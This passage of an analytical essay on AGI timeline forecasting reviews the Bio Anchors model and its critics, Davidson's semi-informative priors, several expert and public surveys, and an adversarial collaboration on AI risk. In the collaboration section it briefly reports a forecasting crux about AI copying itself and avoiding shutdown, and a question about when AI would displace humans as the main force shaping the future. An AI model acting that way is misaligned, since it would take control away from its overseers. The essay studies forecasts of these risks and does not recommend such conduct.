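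According to Yudkowsky, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power AGI requires at that level of knowledge. Forecasters can accurately plot only the available computing power. He also expected Cotra's estimate of the required computing power to be too high, because researchers keep looking for methods that need less of it and would probably find one well before 2050.

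Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, answered Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He would also take energy seriously as a basis for forecasts if AI had steadily improved as it used more energy, and if machines had begun to do what insects can do when they used about as much energy as an insect. He thought that computation did have such a record.

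Karnofsky's main reply was that the model is better at limiting the range of plausible dates than at picking one. Once a company can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, he argued, someone will probably have built transformative AI that way or found a cheaper way. Yudkowsky had anticipated this argument. He objected that the limit is worthless if brute-force training wouldn't produce transformative AI, and he suspected that a network like GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, however large it was.

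Karnofsky has been closer to right in that exchange so far. Networks kept improving as companies made them larger, but the companies also added new training methods, so nobody has tested exactly the network Yudkowsky described. Yudkowsky was probably right, though, that 2050 was too late a forecast for AGI. He had argued that AGI would come sooner whether present methods succeeded quickly or researchers replaced them.

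Cotra and Karnofsky both needed judgement, however, to get from an upper limit to a median. Cotra treated her result as a rough central estimate. She thought it overstated the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, when data or regulation might hold companies back, and understated it in the long run, when researchers might have found another route. Karnofsky (2021), in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, put the chance at 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He says he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, which on most topics he would translate into a probability of 60–65%. He lowered it to 50% because he thought such a dramatic claim carries a burden of proof, a reason unrelated to the brain or the price of chips.

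### The number that was wrong

By the time Alexander (2026) reviewed the model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, many forecasters expected AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He concluded that Cotra had been right about most of what critics attacked, including the importance of computation and the growth in spending. Her largest error was assuming that algorithmic efficiency would grow by about 30% a year, when it grew by about 200% a year.

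Alexander used a comparison that John Crox made in 2025 with Epoch AI's data. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, faster algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference and more computation for the rest. The base-10 growth exponent was 1.03 instead of 0.56, an error almost as large as the halving in the example above.

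GPT-3's training took about 10^23 operations in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10^34. By a rough calculation, effective computation would reach that level in about 2041 if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and in about 2031 if it grew 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later than 2041, partly because she expected growth to slow after 2025. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), by Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, describes a newer version of the model. It allows for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox used Epoch AI's growth rates in this version, the model gave 2030.

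Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress toward transformative AI would be slower, because researchers can't directly practise on a task that no machine can do yet, so she chose a halving time of two to three years. Choosing a slower rate made her error worse but did not cause most of it, since even a halving time of 16 months means an improvement of only 68% a year. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019.

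She had said openly that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. The strange anchors drew much criticism but mattered little. Alexander reports that the result barely changes if one keeps only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

The forecast was also overconfident. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had pointed out that the model used single values for the rates at which hardware and algorithms improve. Those rates affect the date more than the anchors do, so allowing for error in them would have widened the spread and raised the chance by 2031 above 10%.

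Cotra had changed her mind well before these measurements. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared, her median moved from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 35% chance by 2036, up from 18% originally. She revised her forecast because she had lowered the standard for what counts as transformative, found short-horizon training more promising, and seen AI improve surprisingly fast. The first two reasons are judgements about what transformative AI requires, and a forecaster might have hoped the anchors would replace such judgements.

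### AGI as one ambitious goal among many

In an earlier report, written for Open Philanthropy in 2021, Davidson tried a method that needs no estimate of the brain. He asked how likely AGI would seem to someone who knew only when researchers began trying to build it, that they had not yet succeeded, and how such efforts usually turn out. He called the answers "semi-informative priors". A prior is the probability a person starts from before looking at more detailed evidence.

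The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple rule for such cases in the 18th century. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). For AI research the rule starts absurdly high, with a 50% chance of success in the first year. Davidson therefore let the starting chance depend on the record of comparable projects. If the chance in the first year was 1/*m*, then after *n* failed years

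chance of success next year = 1 / (*m* + *n*)

and

chance of success within *k* years = *k* / (*m* + *n* + *k* − 1)

Suppose the effort began with the Dartmouth conference in 1956 and 2026 ends without AGI, which makes 70 failed years. With *m* = 300, close to Davidson's central choice, the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1/370, or 0.27%. The table shows how much this chance depends on *m*.

| Chance in the first year | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
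|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 12% | 41% |
| 1 in 50 | 8% | 30% |
| 1 in 300 | 3% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 4% |

Davidson's overall estimate of the probability of AGI was about 8% by 2036 and 18% by 2100. Counting only years, with *m* = 300, would have given about 4% by 2036. His estimate was higher because he also measured effort by the number of researchers and the amount of computing power, both of which were growing quickly.

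To choose *m*, a forecaster has to decide which projects AGI resembles. Davidson considered several classes, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build and famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The choice is hard to make neutrally. The United States landed people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal, while physicists have worked on fusion power since the 1950s without producing electricity for sale. Someone who thinks AGI mainly needs money and engineering will compare it with the Moon landing, while someone who thinks it needs deep new ideas will choose harder cases. Yudkowsky similarly argues that base rates help only if the past cases are similar enough to the new one. A forecaster can't judge that similarity without some idea of what AGI is.

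The formula also leaves out progress. It counts 2026 as another failure, so the chance for 2027 falls slightly, however much AI improved during the year. Davidson meant the result as a starting point for forecasters to adjust for evidence of progress.

Forecasters can use the prior in that way to work out how strong their evidence has to be. With *m* = 300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 starts at about 1%. To raise it to 50%, a forecaster has to believe that AI systems like today's are about 90 times as likely to exist if AGI is that close as if it isn't. Someone who thinks of intelligence as solving hard problems might accept that ratio, but someone who thinks that AGI also has to learn from long experience might say that today's systems could easily exist decades before it.

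### Where the informal assumptions went

Neither method has clearly produced better dates than informal judgement. In 2020 Cotra's median was close to the Metaculus users' median and about ten years earlier than the AI researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence. Nobody can score any of these forecasts yet because AGI has not arrived. The forecasts also define the event differently. Davidson's prior gives much lower probabilities than most current forecasts, but he designed it to leave out the evidence those forecasts use.

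Cotra's method has an advantage over a survey answer because other people can find its mistakes. When algorithms improved faster than she expected, she could replace one set of numbers and calculate a new date, whereas a survey answer of "2060" includes no assumptions that anyone could correct. Sarma and colleagues want independent experts to test the assumptions of influential computation-based models as thoroughly as scientists test climate models. Karnofsky cautions that the two kinds of model differ, because climate models try to include every major influence on temperature, while Cotra's leaves out some factors that are almost certain to matter, such as how hard it is to create suitable training tasks.

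Informal assumptions remain in the numbers that nobody can measure. Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty. Choosing one means taking a view on whether a mind can learn what it needs from short exercises or has to live through long projects. Moving from the medium horizon to the short one makes the forecast date four or five years earlier at the growth rate she assumed, and about two and a half years earlier at the measured rate.

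The 10% she set aside in case every anchor was too low matters more. Someone like Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who thinks present methods lack several deep ideas, could accept all her estimates of hardware, spending and the brain but raise that 10% to 50%. If the other weights shrink in proportion, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 falls from 78% to 43%, and the median date moves past 2100.

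## Do people from different fields forecast differently, and does discussion change their minds?

Forecasters who base their estimates on the brain or past technologies still have to judge what AGI requires, and their professional training could influence that judgement. A philosopher of mind, an economist and an engineer at an AI company have learned to ask different questions about intelligence, so if training matters much, they should forecast different dates for AGI. Several surveys have put the same questions to people from different fields, and in one project, people who disagreed argued with each other for eight weeks.

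### Philosophers and engineers in 2012

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. One group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where Hubert Dreyfus was a main speaker. Most of its members did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily. The table gives each group's median answers.

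| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on building AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

The philosophers and theorists gave a median date two years earlier than the most-cited AI authors did, which doesn't fit the idea that thinking hard about minds makes people expect AGI late. The AGI researchers stood out more, with the earliest median and the shortest span between 10% and 90%, at 43 years, so they were also the most confident.

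Opinions varied far more within each group than between groups. The standard deviation of the 50% dates was over a century in every group, although much of that must have come from a few people who chose extremely distant years.

### Ideas about the route to AGI

Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most, and let people tick as many as they liked. These came top:

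| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Designs that combine several mental abilities | 42% |
| Algorithms found by studying the brain | 42% |
| Neural networks | 40% |
| Faster hardware | 37% |
| Very large datasets | 36% |
| Systems with a body | 35% |

Cognitive science got more votes than any of the three things companies later combined to build today's language models: neural networks, enormous datasets and faster hardware. AlexNet, which persuaded much of the field to take neural networks seriously, had won its contest only weeks before the first invitations went out. The vote for cognitive science was still partly justified, because psychologists such as David Rumelhart helped develop neural networks as models of the mind, and some respondents may have been thinking of that work.

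Müller and Bostrom put this question first partly to learn whether people who favored a particular approach gave different dates, for instance whether those who thought AI needs a body would expect it to take longer. They found no relevant correlations.

This survey found no sign that people's ideas about what AI needs affect their forecasts, and few others have tested this so directly. But the test was weak, because ticked boxes are a poor measure of how a person thinks of intelligence, and with 170 replies, a correlation below about 0.15 could not be distinguished from chance. Some people may also have ticked boxes carelessly. About 30 chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only seven answered "never" when asked in what year such machines would have a 50% chance of existing.

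The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main scientific societies, ran a survey for a 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. People who hold this view may still expect AGI early, since at least 18% of respondents to the Cybernews poll gave an early date and also believed that AGI needs a breakthrough.

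### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had organized the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, began surveying a panel of experts about AI roughly once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three surveys. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. The institute pays participants and gives prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

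Forecasts differed little between the four kinds of expert, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. However, the groups are too small to rule out moderate differences. With 76 computer scientists and 68 economists, a survey will often miss a real difference of less than about half a standard deviation.

Experts differed more from the public. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. (AI had passed both figures by September 2026.) The groups still overlapped a great deal. A randomly chosen expert would expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public only about 58% of the time.

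Murphy and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in forecasts came from experts disagreeing with each other and how much from each expert being unsure. They used a standard identity:

total variance = average of each expert's own variance + variance of the experts' mean forecasts

Suppose half the experts expect a figure of 20, half expect 40, and each expert's forecast has a standard deviation of 10. The average variance within forecasts is 10² = 100. The two means are each 10 away from the overall mean of 30, so the variance between experts is also 100. Uncertainty within forecasts and disagreement between experts therefore each account for half the total variance.

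The real result was almost the same, with 49% of the variation coming from experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement. For the share of US work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030, the median forecast was 18%, and the combined forecasts had a standard deviation of 22 points. That works out at about 16 points for a typical expert's own uncertainty and 15 for the disagreement between experts. A typical expert was therefore unsure enough to regard a typical colleague's forecast as plausible. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, by contrast, respondents split into two confident groups on full automation of labor.

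### The panel's dates for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median forecast for the year this happens, assuming it does, was 2050.

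The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. The date by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not to arrive is therefore later than 2050. Multiplying the probabilities that assume arrival this century by 80% gives a rough overall forecast.

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
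| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, about thirty years later than leaders of AI companies usually predict. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

The question is also indirect, because panelists predict what other panelists will say, not whether AGI will exist. An earlier question about scenarios for 2030 had the same form. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out an error related to that framing, and the institute revised its report.

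The panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so it also shows how their opinions change. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, participants forecast how important AI would be by 2040. They used a scale by the statistician Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

| Group | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
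| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters closed about half their gap with the experts, presumably because both groups were watching the same AI progress. The public's forecasts hardly changed, and 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast.

### When computers will have experiences

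Forecasters' training ought to matter most on questions that philosophers have studied for centuries and most engineers have not, such as whether a computer could feel anything. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people, including digital minds specialists, AI researchers, philosophers, cognitive scientists and professional forecasters. They defined "digital minds" as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median probability that such systems would exist was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

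Caviola and Saad note that the larger survey *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* found the same median year, 2050, among AI researchers and the US public. So three groups with very different knowledge of the subject gave the same median. They may all be right, but 2050 is also a round number that comes easily to people with no firm view.

Of the 67 participants, 89% thought digital minds were unlikely to come before AGI, so they probably expected AGI earlier than digital minds. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. People uninterested in the subject had little reason to spend an afternoon on the questions.

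### Economists on fast and slow AI

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to consider three scenarios, from slow to very rapid AI progress by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 ordinary Americans took part between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists, AI experts and superforecasters agreed that AI would be much more capable by 2030.

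The economists expect even extremely rapid AI progress to change the economy only moderately. According to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), they predict that in this scenario annual growth would be 3.5% in 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025, and there would be about 10 million fewer jobs. An economist could therefore expect AI companies to deliver everything they promise for 2030 and still not expect transformative AI by 2050, if "transformative" means a tenfold acceleration in growth.

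Only 5.2% of the variance in the forecasts was between scenarios. If the experts all learned today which scenario would come true, the standard deviation of their forecasts would fall by less than 3%, because √(1 − 0.052) is about 0.974. The rest of their disagreement is about what a given level of AI would do to growth and jobs. Economists have studied that question for earlier technologies, but none of those could do most mental work, so it is unclear how far their expertise applies.

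This result is about economic effects, not about when machines will match people. It does suggest that a forecaster who defines AGI by its effect on growth needs to think less about what intelligence is and more about how quickly businesses can use the technology.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

The gap is much wider between people who build AI and everyone else. In August 2026 Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff, and the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults similar questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The table adds figures from two news reports, TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* (in Italian) and IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* (in Chinese).

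| Belief | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a study like a qualified professional | about 25% | about 25% |
| AI will do research by itself by 2027 | 38% | about 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work AI could do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Median growth rate of the US economy in 2030, implied by their answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

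The two groups agree about the present and disagree about the future. A person's conception of intelligence should affect how large a gap they see between today's AI and AGI, yet on this task both groups saw about the same gap. They differed over how fast AI would close it, which depends more on beliefs about research and investment. (The agreement may be partly a coincidence. Someone who has only read a chatbot's essays and someone who has watched an AI agent run experiments could both answer "yes" for different reasons.)

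Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of the staff. This gap looks more like a difference in ideas about intelligence. Someone who says AI will never make a scientific discovery probably believes that the work requires something no machine can have, and isn't estimating a rate of progress.

Anthropic's staff are likely to be better informed than the public, because they can often try models before release and have larger budgets for using AI. But they work for a company that sells AI, and its value depends heavily on what people think AI will be able to do. Expecting fast progress may also help a person get hired there and stay.

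Experience with AI seems to account for only part of the gap between the US public and Anthropic staff. Researchers asked about eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. Among US adults who had never used AI, 28% expected it to manage at least seven of the eight by 2030. The share was 56% among those who regularly used it at work, which is still 40 points below the 96% among Anthropic staff. We also can't attribute all of the 28-point difference between non-users and regular users to experience, since people who already think highly of AI are more likely to use it.

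AI company staff have a financial interest, but that doesn't make their forecasts wrong. In Benjamin Todd's scoring of recent forecasts, leaders of AI companies were more accurate than the general public.

### Why a group's dates don't show what its training did

People often choose their fields because of what they already believe. Someone who thinks AGI is near has a strong reason to study it or join a company that is building it, whereas someone who thinks it is centuries away will probably work on something else. AGI researchers could therefore give early dates even if their work had not affected their views. Skeptics who go to conferences on the philosophy of AI may likewise have been skeptical before they entered the field.

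People also choose whether to answer a survey. If 30% of a profession expects AGI soon, and these people are twice as likely as their colleagues to reply, they will make up 46% of the replies. Something similar happened in Müller and Bostrom's survey, where 65% of the people at the AGI conferences replied but only about 10% of the Greek association did. Two of the survey's groups, including the AGI one, had also attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organized.

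The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has similar problems. Only 57 of the 1,640 people on its industry list took part, compared with 96 of the 881 on its policy list. Among the experts who took part, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about advanced AI, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues gave over-represented groups less weight and the others more, which barely changed the results. But weighting can correct only for measured differences, and the researchers couldn't measure what people who ignored the invitation thought about AI.

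Selection can hide an effect of training as well as create the appearance of one. Many of the panel's economists study AI or attend conferences about it, so they may think more like computer scientists than most economists do. If training in economics did make people expect slower progress, these economists' forecasts might not show it.

Shared news also brings the groups closer together. At an AGI conference in 2009, 21 enthusiasts gave a median of 2045 for even odds of AI doing Nobel-level research, according to Müller and Bostrom. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that by September 2026, 44% of US adults thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The questions differ somewhat, but a large share of the public now expects such research 15 years sooner than the enthusiasts' median. Few of them can have studied much cognitive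 science or computer science since 2009. The share had been 39% a month earlier, and OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem during that month, though nobody has shown that this news caused the rise.

### Eight weeks of argument

For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics in April and May 2023. The worried participants were all experts in relevant subjects. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

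Both groups were forecasting the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization by 2100. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these small changes had little to do with the debate. Three of six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

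Misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed, since each side could summarize the other's arguments well. They also didn't disagree much about whether AI would become very capable. Skeptics gave a 90% chance, and worried participants 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work. (Two people can of course agree about 2100 and still expect AGI forty years apart.)

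The two groups disagreed about what would happen next. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future, the worried group gave a median of 2045 and the skeptics 2450. They differed on how soon AI would be far better than people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas about intelligence. The worried participants reasoned that intelligence brings power, because more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and some of them thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do great harm. The worried participants were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many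 steps. The two sides could have agreed on what AI can do and still kept their different forecasts.

The participants looked for "cruxes", events that would happen or not by 2030 and would change their minds. To see how a crux works, take a worried participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. They might lower it to 6.2% if some event happens and raise it to 29.7% if it doesn't. If they think the event is 20% likely, their expected forecast is still 25%:

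0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

One of the best cruxes the participants identified was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The institute found no short-term event that would come close to settling the argument.

For both sides, one of the most informative future events was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is mostly reasonable, since a trusted colleague who changes their mind has probably learned something. But it also means a person's forecast can depend on their friends as well as their evidence, much as Abram Demski's date for AGI depended on whom he had talked to last.

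The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how most people respond to argument. In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, Rosenberg (2025) presents the project as a study of the limits of this method. The participants were also debating risk, and people may be slower to change their minds about risk than about when AGI will arrive. Still, the much larger persuasion tournament had produced the same result.

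### An experiment on training

No one appears to have randomly assigned some forecasters to read cognitive science and checked whether it changed their AGI dates. Without such an experiment, the institute may already have the best available evidence. In its second survey, panelists predicted which AI weaknesses experts would still consider serious cognitive limitations in 2030, and in its eighth they gave dates for AGI. Researchers could check whether the panelists who expect more of these limitations to remain also give later dates. That would be a better test than Müller and Bostrom's list of approaches, although it couldn't show which belief came first.

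An experiment could. Forecasters from several fields would first give the probability of AGI by 2030, 2035, 2050 and 2100 on one fixed definition. Researchers would then assign each person at random to read one of four texts of equal length:

- a cognitive scientist's case that AI lacks something essential to human thought;
- an equally strong case, also from cognitive science, that it does not;
- data on trends in what AI can do;
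- an article on an unrelated subject.

Participants would forecast again right afterward and a month later, since people often drift back to their old opinions. Including the case for each side matters because otherwise participants might shift their forecasts in the direction they thought the researchers wanted.

The number of people required depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a real difference, each group needs about

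n = 16 × (σ/δ)² × (1 − r²)

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the forecasts, δ is the difference to detect, and r is the correlation between a person's forecasts before and after. Suppose that forecasts of AGI by 2035 have a standard deviation of 25 points, that r is 0.8, and that a five-point difference would be worth knowing about. Each group then needs about 144 people, or 576 in all. The panel's 339 experts could fill only two of the four groups, but its 1,400 members of the public could fill all of them.

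If one of the two cognitive science groups moved its dates later and the other moved them earlier, that would show that ideas about intelligence affect timelines, at least for a while. If both groups kept their medians but widened their ranges, that would mean cognitive science mainly makes people less sure. If neither group changed more than the people who had read about something else, the differences between fields would probably come more from who enters them than from what people learn there.
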